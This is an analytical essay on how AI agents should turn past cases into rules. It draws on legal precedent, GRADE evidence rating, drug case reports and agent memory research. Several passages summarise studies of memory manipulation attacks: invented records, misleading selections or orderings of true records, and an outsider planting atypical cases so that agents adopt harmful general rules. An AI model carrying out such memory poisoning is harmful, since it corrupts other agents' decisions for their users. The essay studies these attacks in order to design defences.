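All the defences so far look for memories that an agent shouldn't trust. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *MemForm* that an agent can also go wrong when every record in its memory is genuine. They changed an agent's memory in several ways and checked whether its decisions changed. In some tests, they replaced part of its history with invented records. In others, the history was genuine, but the memory kept a misleading selection of it or processed the same records in a different order. They also tested genuine cases whose lessons the agent applied too widely.

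The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions on which the changed memory led the model to choose the wrong answer. Pan and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly both with no memory and with an unaltered memory.

| Model | Invented records | Misleading selection of true records | Misleading order of true records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 71.8% | 71.3% | 86.8% |
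| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.7% | 68.3% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 44.1% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.1% | 52.4% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.5% | 84.3% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.2% | 68.9% | 56.8% |

Claude Sonnet 5 resisted invented records best, but selected true records still misled it more than half the time. The columns are only roughly comparable because each covers a different set of questions.

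Labels of origin, which Pan and colleagues didn't test, should help mainly against invented records. If Zanric's maker sends a false report of an Ellery failure, the label shows that it came from outside. If the maker instead stages a real failure, the software correctly labels it as the agent's own experience. Labels also don't expose a one-sided selection of true records, because each record is labeled correctly, and they don't show the order in which the agent processed its cases.

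The defences that Pan and colleagues tested helped little. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a keyword filter changed nothing. The most effective defence lowered the average across all types of manipulation from 58.8% to 50.6%, mostly by reducing the effect of order, but did nothing against misleading selections.

The models did much better with all the records than with a misleading selection. On the questions used to test selection, DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate of correct choices rose from 28.8% to 96.2%, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 47.6% to 93.7%. Some of the gain may come from having more evidence. Processing the records in random order also helped, raising DeepSeek's rate from 42.1% to 77.5% on the questions used to test order. The researchers chose the selections and the orders themselves, so the results don't show how easily an outsider could impose them on a working agent.

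## How many cases it takes before a rule binds

An agent that reads all of its records still has to decide how many cases it needs before it turns a lesson into a rule. In some legal systems a single ruling is enough, while others have required five in a row. Medicine has no fixed number, because guideline panels care at least as much about how researchers gathered the cases as about how many there are.

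### One ruling or five

In common-law countries, one decision by a higher court binds the courts below it. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who thought the core of such a system was that judges must sometimes follow decisions they disagree with. The advantage is that a rule takes effect quickly. Once one car buyer had won against Buick, the next could rely on the same rule without waiting for more courts to agree. The disadvantage is that one unusual case can set the rule for all the ordinary cases that follow.

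Countries whose law rests mainly on written codes, such as France, have traditionally given a single ruling less force. Under the doctrine of *jurisprudence constante*, past decisions carry much weight only when a long series of them agrees. One odd ruling therefore does little damage, and Caputo cites a 1929 article in which Robert Henry argues that this may be the better kind of precedent. But people can't be sure of the law while the series is growing, and nobody can say exactly when it is long enough.

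Mexico first required a fixed number of cases in 1882. For most questions, a point of law became binding only after the Supreme Court had decided it the same way five times, with no contrary ruling in between. In December 2012, one of the court's chambers ruled in favour of same-sex couples from Oaxaca who wanted to marry. Lower courts didn't have to follow that reasoning until June 2015, when the chamber had five matching rulings. Until then, couples who sued depended on finding a judge who agreed.

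Mexico dropped the five-ruling requirement for its Supreme Court in 2021. A single ruling then became binding if eight of the full court's 11 judges supported it, or four of the five in a chamber, as summarised in the Poder Judicial de la Ciudad de México's edition of the *Ley de Amparo*. In 2025 the court lost its chambers and shrank to nine judges. Six votes are now enough to make a ruling binding, according to the Supreme Court's booklet *El inicio del Tercer periodo "De la Justicia con el Pueblo"* (2026), and only the reasons needed to justify the decision bind other courts. Federal circuit courts can still make a binding rule by repetition, with five unanimous rulings.

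Suppose a court decides a difficult question correctly 80% of the time. If its first ruling binds, the rule will be wrong 20% of the time. If the court instead needs five matching rulings in a row, and each ruling is independent, the rule will be wrong only about 0.3% of the time. But the court will need about ten cases on average to establish the rule, because every contrary ruling restarts the count.

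Real rulings are rarely independent. The same judges may hear all five cases, and they will remember their earlier decisions. If they repeat their first ruling each time, they reach five sooner, but the rule is wrong 20% of the time, the same as if the first ruling had been binding.

Mexico's Supreme Court no longer requires five rulings to make a rule binding, but it still requires a large majority. Eight judges who hear one case can correct each other's reasoning, so a single judge with unusual views matters less. But all eight see the same facts, so their agreement does little to prevent a rule based on an unusual case. Five rulings guard against that better, provided the cases really differ.

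Brazil requires both repetition and a large majority. Since 2004 its constitution has allowed the Supreme Federal Court to approve *binding summaries*, short statements of a legal rule that all other courts and the public administration must follow. The court needs "repeated decisions" on a constitutional question and the votes of two thirds of its members (eight of 11). The constitution doesn't say how many decisions, which leaves the court some freedom. In August 2008 the court overturned a murder conviction because the defendant had worn handcuffs in front of the jury. Within a week it approved a binding summary that restricted the use of handcuffs in general. It also cited a few older decisions, but critics objected that these hardly amounted to repetition.

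| System | Decisions needed | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Common law | One, by a higher court | Usually a majority of the judges hearing the case |
| *Jurisprudence constante* | A long, consistent series | No fixed number |
| Mexico's Supreme Court before 2021, for most questions | Five in a row | Eight of 11, or four of five in a chamber, each time |
| Mexico's Supreme Court now | One | Six of nine |
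| Mexico's federal circuit courts | Five in a row | All three judges, each time |
| Brazil's binding summaries | Repeated decisions, no fixed number | Eight of 11 |

### How medicine rates evidence

Counting studies would mislead a guideline panel, because ten poor studies may be worth less than one good one. Many panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a method that Gordon Guyatt, Andrew Oxman and colleagues described in the *BMJ* in 2008. Reviewers take all the studies of one outcome, such as deaths within a year, and rate their certainty in the result as high, moderate, low or very low.

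Randomised trials start with a high rating. Observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without deciding who gets the treatment, start with a low one because people who receive a treatment often differ from those who don't. Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons or raise it for three. Single case reports usually end up with a very low rating.

| Reason | Effect on rating | What reviewers look for |
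|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Down | Flaws in the studies, such as many patients dropping out |
| Inconsistency | Down | Results that differ between studies for no clear reason |
| Indirectness | Down | Patients, treatments or outcomes unlike the ones in question |
| Imprecision | Down | Too few patients or events to pin down the size of the effect |
| Publication bias | Down | Signs that researchers left unwelcome results unpublished |
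| Large effect | Up | For example, a risk that at least doubles or halves |
| Dose-response | Up | A stronger effect at higher doses |
| Opposing bias | Up | An effect that appears even though the likely distortions would hide it |

Each problem usually lowers the rating by one level, or two if it is very serious. A very large effect, such as a fivefold increase in risk, can raise the rating by two levels. Adding more cases mainly reduces imprecision and does not correct the other four problems.

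By these standards, the run log for Ellery and Zanric is observational evidence. Each tool has 240 runs, which is plenty to detect a difference of this size. But if the agent tended to give Zanric the largest files, Zanric's lower success rate might be due to file size, and another thousand runs chosen in the same way wouldn't show whether it was.

GRADE rates certainty about the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. A strong recommendation means that nearly all well-informed patients would want the treatment, while a weak one means that many might reasonably refuse it. The panel also considers the size of the benefits and harms, what patients care about and often the cost. It may make a weak recommendation from excellent trials if a drug prevents strokes but causes serious bleeding, because patients will weigh those risks differently. It may also make a strong recommendation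 from poor evidence if patients are likely to die without treatment. A panel could have very low certainty that codeine in breast milk kills babies and still advise mothers to take something else, because better painkillers are available.

A playbook entry such as "DO NOT use Ellery" combines the two judgments, so a later session can't tell whether the agent had strong evidence or was just being careful. Recording them in separate fields would be more useful. After one failed export, the agent could record very low certainty that Ellery is broken and a firm recommendation to send a test file first, since the test takes almost no effort.

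Recommendations with better evidence also tend to last longer. In a 2014 study in *JAMA*, Mark Neuman and colleagues followed 619 recommendations of the strongest class from American heart guidelines into each guideline's next edition. The later panels kept 80% of them, weakened or reversed 9% and left out 11%. They kept 90.5% of those based on several randomised trials, 81.0% of those based on one trial or on observational data, and 73.7% of those based on expert opinion. After the researchers adjusted for differences between guidelines, the odds that a panel would weaken, reverse or omit a recommendation were more than three times as high if it was not based on several randomised trials.

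A recommendation's survival is only a rough sign that it was right. A panel may leave out good advice because every doctor already follows it, or keep a mistaken opinion because nobody has tested it.

### What a first report is worth

Case reports rate poorly under GRADE, but many turn out to be correct. In *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Venning (1982) reviewed 47 anecdotal first reports of side effects that four leading medical journals had published in 1963. After 18 years, 35 of them (74%) seemed clearly correct.

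But Venning found 28 of the 47 reports convincing enough to count as correct without further evidence. In some, the patient reacted immediately or at the place where the drug touched the body. In others, the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again, or it fitted what doctors already knew about how the drug worked. The other 19 reports needed further evidence, and later research confirmed only seven of them, or about 37%. The overall figure of 74% therefore depends heavily on Venning's own judgment of the 28.

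The 12 unconfirmed reports may still have been right. Eight involved rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, and a drug that causes such a condition extremely rarely might not do so again in 18 years. The other four involved common problems, such as hair loss in women taking the contraceptive pill. Doctors published more reports of hair loss, but these didn't settle whether the pill was the cause, because many women who don't take it also lose hair.

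The number of reports needed depends on how often the event would happen anyway. Venning accepted a link between degraded forms of the antibiotic tetracycline and a rare kidney disorder after reports of five patients. Few people take degraded tetracycline and few develop the disorder, so five people with both were very unlikely to be a coincidence. Similarly, five deleted databases would be much stronger evidence of a common cause than five failed exports from a tool that fails one night in six, because databases are rarely deleted by chance.

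Waiting for confirmation can also leave people exposed to a real danger for years. One of the seven reports that researchers later confirmed described a heart attack in a woman on the pill. The first confirming study came seven years after the report, and doctors generally accepted the link between the pill and heart attacks only after 13 years.

Researchers often don't try to confirm a suspected drug reaction after a journal reports it. Loke, Price and colleagues followed up 63 suspected reactions that five journals had reported in 1997 (*Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, 2006). By 2003, researchers had not investigated 52 of them (83%) in any detail, and controlled studies supported the link in only three. Yet two British drug reference works had added some of the warnings, 15 in one and seven in the other. Research had confirmed only one of the added warnings in each,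 so doctors could mistake the unconfirmed ones for established advice.

Russmann (2006) replied in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions do what they are supposed to do* that case reports are meant to generate signals and do so efficiently. This is a fair defence of the reports, but signals are of limited use if five in six get no follow-up. It also doesn't justify reference works that present a signal as a finding.

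### When one case is enough

Some single cases need no confirmation. *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (Aronson and Hauben, 2006) describes four kinds of side effect that one well-documented case can establish with great confidence.

The harmful material may be the drug itself. If a laboratory finds that a patient's kidney stone is made almost entirely of triamterene, a drug that increases urine production, there is little doubt that the stone came from the drug. A trace of triamterene would be much weaker evidence, because it could have settled on a stone that was already there.

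The place or pattern of the injury may also identify the drug, as when a patient holds aspirin against the gums and gets an ulcer at that spot. Sometimes doctors can reproduce the reaction safely. If they suspect that a drug causes an allergic reaction in sunlight, they can put the drug on one patch of skin and a harmless substance on another, with and without ultraviolet light. Finally, a laboratory may find that the batch of medicine contains the same organism that infected the patient.

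In each example, the evidence would be very hard to explain if the drug weren't the cause. Such evidence multiplies the odds in the calculation by a very large number, so one case can count as much as many ordinary ones. An agent can sometimes get evidence this strong too. A notice from Ellery's operator that the server has closed permanently is far stronger evidence than one error message, provided the agent has checked that the operator sent it.

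Even a definitive case shows only that a drug can cause a harm. Aronson and Hauben note that researchers need other data to work out how often it does. One kidney stone containing triamterene can justify listing stones as a side effect of the drug, but a doctor can't judge from it whether the risk is high enough to choose another drug.

In the codeine case, the morphine in the dead baby's blood was not evidence of this kind, because it didn't show how the drug had reached him.

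### One letter, 608 citations

A result from a large number of patients can also mislead when doctors apply it to different people. In January 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. As Becker describes in a *BMJ* editorial, the letter reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital patients, roughly a third of whom had received opioids. Porter and Jick found only four well-documented cases in patients with no history of addiction.

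In 2017, Pamela Leung, David Juurlink and colleagues published a study of how other researchers had used the letter. The Daily Beast's *How a Doctor's Letter Kicked Off America's Opioid and Heroin Crisis* gives their figures. They found 608 citations, with a sizable increase after OxyContin, a powerful opioid painkiller, came onto the market in 1995. Of the citing articles, 439 (72.2%) used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare, and 491 (80.8%) didn't mention that its patients had been in hospital. One article quoted by CBS News claimed that pain patients who had never abused drugs were "literally at no risk for addiction".

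In GRADE's terms, the main problem was indirectness. Hospital staff control patients' doses, whereas someone with chronic back pain may take opioids at home for years. There was probably a risk of bias too. Juurlink told CBS News that hospital databases were so limited in 1980 that the letter may have missed cases, including any that came to light after patients went home. Adding a million more hospital patients from the same database would not have fixed either problem.

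The citations made matters worse because they looked like additional support. A doctor who saw the claim in a dozen articles might reasonably have thought that a dozen teams had studied it, but many of those articles led back to the same five sentences. *Shifting interpretations in evidence and guidance in pain and opioids research* examines another small source that was also cited widely, a 1986 report on 38 patients who took opioids for chronic pain, and finds more than 500 citations to it.

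Citation counts can't show how much the letter changed prescribing. Juurlink thinks the letter was a key part of how manufacturers persuaded doctors that addiction was not a concern, but manufacturers also used salespeople and advertising. Without the letter, they might have cited something else.

### How agents keep score

Some agents count support for their lessons. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example. The agent first works through a set of training tasks and retries the ones it fails. A language model then reads records of either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task or several successes at different tasks, and updates a list of lessons. Each new lesson starts with a count of two. An upvote or an edit adds one, a downvote subtracts one, and the system deletes any lesson that reaches zero.

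The count is meant to remove bad lessons, since even a successful run may include poor choices. But a vote doesn't necessarily reflect whether a lesson works. The model is instructed to upvote a rule that is "strongly relevant" to the task and to downvote one that contradicts or duplicates another, so a correct lesson can lose votes because a similar one is on the list. Editing a rule counts as support for it, so the new wording keeps every vote for the old one.

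The agent finishes its training runs before the model writes any lessons, so a lesson can't influence the runs that the model uses to judge it. But a successful run may appear once beside a failed attempt and again in a list of successes, so one case can count as two votes. The instructions also tell the model not to mention particular runs in its lessons, because the lessons should apply generally. A reader who sees a lesson with a count of seven can't tell from its text whether the votes came from five tasks or from two.

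ACE counts how often the agent marks each playbook entry as helpful or harmful. On financial questions, the model lists the entries it considered relevant when it answered. The reflector then compares the answer with the correct one, if available, and tags each of those entries as helpful, harmful or neutral. This is closer to a test than ExpeL's votes, because the model had the entry in front of it when it answered. But the agent doesn't answer the question again without the entry, so the tag is still the reflector's opinion about what caused the result. Agents often make little use of the lessons they read, and an entry can easily get credit for an answer the model would have given anyway.

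ACE's training can also count the same case several times. In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues let the agent go through its training tasks up to five times, so an entry it wrote after its first attempt at a question could collect four "helpful" marks from that question alone. An entry that had helped with four different questions would have the same tally but deserve much more trust. The repetition still improved learning, raising the average score on AppWorld from 56.8% to 59.4%.

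When a playbook becomes too long, ACE merges entries and removes older or less useful ones. Accuracy on FiNER was 78.6% with a limit of 10,000 tokens and 78.3% with a limit of 100,000, so the tighter limit did no visible harm on that test. Deleting entries at random might have worked just as well, so the result doesn't show that the tallies picked the right entries to remove.

### When a lesson supplies its own votes

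A tally is especially misleading when a lesson determines which cases the agent sees. Suppose the playbook contains the bad lesson "Use Zanric first", and the agent follows it for 100 nights, marking it helpful after each successful export and harmful after each failed one. At Zanric's usual success rate, the lesson will get about 60 helpful marks and 40 harmful ones. Ellery would have succeeded on about 84 of those nights, so following the lesson led to about 24 more failed exports, even though the tally appears to give it solid support.

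If the agent uses ExpeL's numbers, it starts each lesson at two, adds one for a success, subtracts one for a failure and deletes the lesson at zero. (ExpeL itself awards votes differently.) The chance that a lesson ever reaches zero is the square of the ratio of failures to successes. For Zanric this is (95/145)², or about 43%, so the bad lesson has about a 57% chance of staying in the playbook forever.

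| Lesson | Helpful marks in 100 nights | Harmful marks | Chance that the system ever deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use Zanric first" | 60 | 40 | 43% |
| "Use Ellery first" | 84 | 16 | 4% |

The table clearly shows that the second lesson is better, but an agent that follows the first never collects the evidence for the second. It sees only that the first lesson has more helpful marks than harmful ones.

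This kind of score mostly measures how easy the task is. A useless reminder to check the date would also get about 84 helpful marks in 100 nights if the agent used Ellery. This may partly explain why the rule that Pham and colleagues found in a harmful group of lessons had 123 helpful tags. On a hard task, where even the best tool succeeds only 40% of the time, the same system would eventually delete every lesson, including the right one.

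One outside source can inflate the count too. Suppose five sessions each read the same doubtful report that Ellery has failed, and each adds a vote to "Ellery is broken". With the figures used earlier for doubtful sources, five independent reports would raise the chance that Ellery is broken from 1% to about 85%. A single report raises it only to 3.5%, however many sessions read it. An agent that counts the five votes as five sources will abandon a tool that is almost certainly working.

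Simple bookkeeping is part of the remedy. The system can store the case and the original source behind each vote, in a separate field if the lesson has to stay general. Ordinary software can then count each case and each source once, and leave out the case that produced the lesson. This would correct the five votes from one report and the four marks from one training question, but not Zanric's 60 helpful marks, which come from 60 different nights. To find out that Ellery would have done better, the agent has to use Ellery on some of those nights.

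## Keeping a rule no wider than its case

A lesson drawn from many cases can still be too broad. Ellery's 202 successes all came from nightly exports of sales records, so they are weak evidence about how it would handle video files. Common-law courts have long experience with this problem, because each judgment settles one dispute and later courts have to work out how it applies to others. They ask which part of the judgment binds them, and then whether the new case differs enough that this part doesn't apply.

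### Which part of a judgment binds

A judgment normally sets out the facts, the disputed legal question, the court's reasoning, its ruling on the question and the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that later courts must take account of the ruling, which lawyers call the *ratio decidendi*, or ratio. Other statements about the law are *obiter dicta*, side remarks that later courts needn't follow. If a court orders a shop to refund a faulty kettle and adds that it would probably say the same about a faulty car, the sentence about the car is a side remark, made with no car dealer there to argue against it.

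Under one common test, a statement in a judgment binds only if the court needed it to reach the outcome. *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2023) notes that lawyers disagree about what "needed" means. In recent years the US Supreme Court has suggested four different answers. The binding part might be the bare proposition that these facts lead to this outcome, the main rationale, anything without which the outcome would have changed, or any proposition on the court's route to its conclusion. The first is much narrower than the last, so two lawyers can agree on what a judgment says and still disagree about how much of it is binding.

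People may also disagree about how general a ruling is. In a famous British case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The ruling could cover only drinks, anything people consume, any article for human use, or anything that can injure someone if its maker is careless. The court's reasoning usually favours one of these readings, but not always.

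An agent has the same choice when it writes a lesson. If Ellery fails on a very large file of sales records, the lesson could be about very large files, sales records, exports or Ellery in general.

A side remark from a high enough court can still prevail over a binding decision. English criminal courts had long used a test for dishonesty from *R v Ghosh*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1982. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court rejected that test in a side remark while deciding a gambler's civil claim against a casino. As Askey (2020) describes in *Stare decisis modified*, criminal courts then had to choose between the binding decision and the higher court's remark. The Court of Appeal followed the remark. According to the Law Gazette's *R v Barton and another* (2020), it treated the remark as a direction because the Supreme Court had told other courts to drop the old test and had given them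 a new one.

### Distinguishing

A court can distinguish a precedent even when its ratio clearly covers the new case. Suppose a trustee wrongly gives away property he holds for someone else, and a court rules that the recipient must return it because she paid nothing for it. A later recipient also paid nothing, but relied on the gift by using the property as security for a loan. A court might let her keep it.

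A later court can narrow an earlier ruling by adding at least one condition, as long as it keeps the original conditions and the new ruling still produces the old result on the old facts. It can do this even when the earlier ruling came from a higher court that it has no power to overrule. That seems strange if precedents are rules, because it lets junior judges rewrite the rules of senior ones.

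In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, the philosopher John Horty argues that courts are gradually building a shared ranking of reasons, and that it is misleading to think of them as making rules and then modifying them.

### The reason model at a refund desk

Horty's account, known as the *reason model*, builds on work by Grant Lamond. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) sets out its formal version. Each relevant fact favours one side, and a reason is a set of facts that favour the same side. When a court decides a case, it ranks the reason it gives for its decision above all the opposing reasons in that case. Later courts may decide as they like, provided they don't contradict that ranking.

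Suppose the clerks at a refund desk agree to respect each other's decisions. A customer brings back a damaged item after the deadline but has the receipt. The clerk accepts the return because of the receipt. Using "<" for "ranks below", the decision creates this ranking:

{late, damaged} < {receipt}

Because the receipt outweighed lateness and damage together, it also outweighs either one alone. If the next customer has a receipt and returns an undamaged item late, the clerk must accept it. Refusing because of the lateness would mean {receipt} < {late}, which contradicts the first decision.

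Another customer has a receipt and a late, damaged item, but also a record of fraud. Nobody has weighed a receipt against fraud, so the first decision doesn't bind the clerk. The clerk may accept the return, or refuse it because of the fraud and add a new ranking, {receipt} < {fraud}. The clerk can't refuse by citing only the lateness and the damage, because the first decision already settled how those compare with a receipt.

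| Later customer | What the first decision requires |
|---|---|
| Receipt, late | Accept |
| Receipt, late, damaged | Accept |
| Receipt, late, damaged, record of fraud | Nothing, because fraud is a new opposing reason |
| No receipt, late | Nothing, because the winning reason is missing |

If the clerk refuses the customer with the record of fraud, both decisions stand, and together they limit later decisions more than the first did alone. The clerk must now refuse any later customer who has a receipt, a late return and a record of fraud, unless something new counts in the customer's favour, such as a safety recall.

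A playbook entry that reads "accept returns with a receipt" leaves out what the clerk weighed. A later session can't tell whether anyone considered fraud and decided the receipt mattered more, or never thought of it. The agent could avoid this by storing the reason for each decision along with the facts against it.

### How a court can empty a precedent

No two cases are identical, so a court that dislikes a precedent can always find some difference. A clerk who thinks the first refund was a mistake might point out that it was for a kettle and the new customer has a toaster. If any difference were enough to set a precedent aside, precedents would hardly bind anyone.

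The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a later court has to treat the earlier case as correctly decided, and may rely on a difference only if it makes the argument against the earlier result stronger than it was on the original facts. For example, the court could rely on a record of fraud but not on a toaster. This test works only if courts can compare the strength of reasons in different cases, which the legal theorist Larry Alexander has argued is generally impossible. Even if he is too pessimistic, judges will sometimes disagree about whether a difference meets the test.

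Courts can also narrow a precedent by using facts that were already present in the original case. Suppose the first customer belonged to the shop's loyalty scheme, although the clerk mentioned only the receipt. A later clerk could turn away someone with a receipt but no membership by saying that the first decision depended on both. Mullins calls this *restrictive reinterpretation*. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, used it on a doctrine that protected employers from claims when one employee injured another. It read the earlier cases as covering only employees engaged in the same activity.

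Mullins proves that if courts narrow every precedent without limit, their original reasons stop mattering. A precedent then binds only when the new facts are at least as favourable to the winning side as the old ones were. Courts in the United States sometimes "confine a case to its facts", keeping its exact result and discarding everything else it stood for. Rice and Boeglin (2019), in *Confining Cases to Their Facts*, object that this lets courts undermine a precedent quietly, without meeting the formal requirements for overruling it.

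Mullins replies that distinguishing and reinterpreting have opposite effects on the ranking. The clerk who refused a refund because of fraud added a ranking and left the earlier one alone, but the clerk who brings in the loyalty scheme removes a ranking, because {late, damaged} now ranks only below {receipt, member}. Mullins therefore treats reinterpretation as limited overruling and sees good reasons to restrict it to courts that can already overrule precedents.

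Later decisions also make reinterpretation harder. If a second clerk has accepted a late return from a non-member because of the receipt, anyone who claims that membership was essential has to explain that decision too. Mullins thinks such a claim would usually be formally permissible but would look unprincipled. This restrains judges, because they publish their reasons and lawyers read them closely. An agent that edits its own playbook has no such audience. In the playbook, a condition added to an old lesson because of a new case also looks the same as one added by rereading the old case, so the system would need to record which it was.

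The reason model starts from precedents that don't contradict each other, but real ones sometimes do. In *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025) formalise the usual common-law solution of following the more recent decision of the higher court. An agent could prefer the newer of two conflicting lessons, but the newer one may have come from a fluke.

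### When a language model handles the refunds

Some systems already show language models past decisions on similar cases alongside a written policy. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested how models use them. They wrote 65 borderline refund, warranty and claim requests under paraphrased versions of nine real policies, including those of Airbnb and Best Buy. The model saw each request with three past cases that nearly copied it. The researchers could change the recorded decisions while keeping the facts, or change the facts instead.

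In one request, an Airbnb guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after about ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved it in three of six attempts. The researchers then added records of three weaker past complaints, such as one about a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. The model approved the hot-water refund in none of six attempts when the records showed that those guests had been refused, and in all six when they showed approvals.

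Across all the requests, changing the recorded decisions from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. The effect fell to 21.8 points when the researchers told the model that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria determine the outcome. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions. The researchers detected no such effect in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

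If the company approved a weak request, consistency is a reason to approve a stronger one. A denial of the weak request is no reason to deny the stronger one, but DeepSeek often treated it as one. When the records included weaker past cases without their decisions, it approved 58.5% of requests. The rate rose to 76.7% when those cases were marked as approved and fell to 32.1% when they were marked as denied. The records gave no reasons for the decisions, and the study didn't test whether adding reasons would help.

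The facts of the past cases also had an effect, in the opposite direction. With no decisions shown, the six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests when the past cases were strong than when they were weak, by 13 to 41 points. DeepSeek did the same in the hot water example. When the past cases involved guests who had no hot water at all or whose host had cancelled, it called the new guest's problem a minor inconvenience. The results fit two explanations. The models may be identifying what the new request lacks, roughly as a judge does when distinguishing a precedent, or the strong cases may simply make them stricter.

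Past cases made some of the best models less accurate. People judged 39 of the requests from the written policy alone, and GPT-6.1 Sol's decisions matched theirs 94.9% of the time when it saw no past cases. When a search program supplied similar cases with correct decisions, agreement fell by 15.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and by 19.7 for Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers had chosen these requests because DeepSeek was undecided on them, and reasonable people might differ on them too, so the effects would probably be smaller on clear requests. The effects were also much smaller when the past cases were near-copies of some other request under the same policy. In that test, changing the recorded decisions moved DeepSeek's approval rate by only 6.3 points, which was too little to rule out chance.

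### True cases that lead to bad rules

An agent can draw a bad rule from a past case even when the case's facts and outcome are correct. Suppose Zanric's maker finds an obsolete file format that only Zanric can export, and gives the agent one such file. The agent confirms that Ellery fails and Zanric works, then writes "Use Zanric for exports". That rule is too broad, because the case only supports using Zanric for that format.

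*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that an outsider with only an ordinary user's access could exploit this weakness. The outsider supplied cases with correct but atypical solutions, and the agents turned those solutions into general rules and applied them to ordinary tasks. The table shows accuracy on those tasks. LangChain and OpenClaw are software frameworks for running agents.

| Agent | Tasks | No memory | Normal memory | Memory with planted cases |
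|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic agent | Maths | 82.6% | 91.4% | 40.3% |
| | Medicine | 84.3% | 87.1% | 42.9% |
| | Tool use | 93.9% | 98.3% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o, LangChain | Maths | 90.6% | 92.9% | 38.6% |
| | Medicine | 83.7% | 85.7% | 44.9% |
| | Tool use | 93.0% | 99.1% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | Maths | 96.0% | 98.9% | 28.6% |
| | Medicine | 91.7% | 93.1% | 69.4% |
| | Tool use | 98.3% | 100.0% | 96.5% |

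In every row, the agent did worse with the planted cases than with no memory. Accuracy fell least on tool use, but there the agents took more than twice as many steps as with normal memory, so the rules still made the work slower and more expensive. GPT-5.4 had the worst result in maths and the best in medicine and tool use. It also ran in a different framework, so the comparison doesn't show whether newer models are safer. The outsider designed the material to mislead, so an odd case that turned up by chance would probably do less damage.

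Limiting the rule's scope deals with the problem directly. "For files in the obsolete format, use Zanric" is correct and would do no harm on an ordinary night. Checking whether the original case is true won't help, because it is, and labelling its origin may not help if the system trusts its users, since the outsider here was a user. The danger resembles Schauer's worry about atypical lawsuits, and the legal remedy carries over fairly well. Before applying the rule to an ordinary file, the agent should ask whether the original case had some special feature that the new one lacks. To do that, it needs to know what happened in the original case.

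### Going back to the original run

A judge who doubts that a precedent fits can reread its facts. Most agents can't check a lesson this way, because they receive it without a record of the run it came from. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiTrace, a memory system that keeps each lesson together with that record.

They first examined how lessons cause harm by collecting 355 failures, from five memory systems, on tasks the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a run of the same task without memory, found where the two diverged and classified the cause.

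| Cause of the failure | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong lesson | 70 | 19.7% |
| It applied a valid lesson outside its scope | 41 | 11.5% |
| It misused a valid lesson in some other way | 45 | 12.7% |
| It followed one lesson when the memory held a better one | 28 | 7.9% |
| No link to any lesson | 171 | 48.2% |

About 52% of the failures therefore traced to something in memory. Lessons applied too widely caused about one failure in nine, fewer than lessons that were wrong to begin with did. The classification relies on the agent's written reasoning, which may not show what caused a failure.

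In WikiTrace, a model reads the record of each training run and writes a summary of why the run succeeded or failed. It also writes up to three lessons, noting when each applies and which run it came from. The system keeps the full record unchanged. On a new task, the agent sees all the lessons and can open the summaries and records. It is instructed to do so if a lesson lacks necessary detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, and again whenever an action fails.

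In PlanCraft, a set of crafting tasks based on Minecraft, a lesson from a failed run warned against a procedure that another lesson recommended. An agent that had only the lessons followed the warning and failed. The WikiTrace agent opened the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked and completed the task.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on eight sets of tasks, including household tasks, science experiments and customer service. The average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the lessons and their sources. The share of previously solved tasks that later failed fell from 6.5% with the lessons alone to 4.5% with sources. Wrong or out-of-scope lessons caused 26 of the classified failures with the lessons alone and 13 with WikiTrace. The average cost per task was 17% higher.

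The regression figures need careful reading because an agent's results vary between runs. When rerun without memory, the agent failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved before. Both versions had lower failure rates than that, so a failure after a lesson was added doesn't prove that the lesson caused it.

Sources helped most when something had gone wrong. In three of the benchmarks, the agent opened them in 22% of its runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. When it opened one after a failed action, an unexpected obstacle or a doubt about a lesson, it scored 10.4 points higher than the agent with lessons alone, compared with 3.7 points higher when nothing had gone wrong. Reading a source changed the agent's plan in 43% of the runs in which it opened one.

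But the agent also did better than its counterpart in runs where it opened no source, and it reported using fewer lessons in those runs. The instruction to check may have made it more selective. Lee and colleagues credit the improvement to the sources, but they added the sources and the instruction together, so their comparison can't show how much each contributed.

On PlanCraft and a set of science tasks, lessons from failed runs alone improved scores more than lessons from successful runs alone, but they also caused the most regressions when used without their sources. Access to the sources cut the regression rate for these lessons from 9.3% to 7.1% on PlanCraft, but only from 9.4% to 8.9% on the science tasks.

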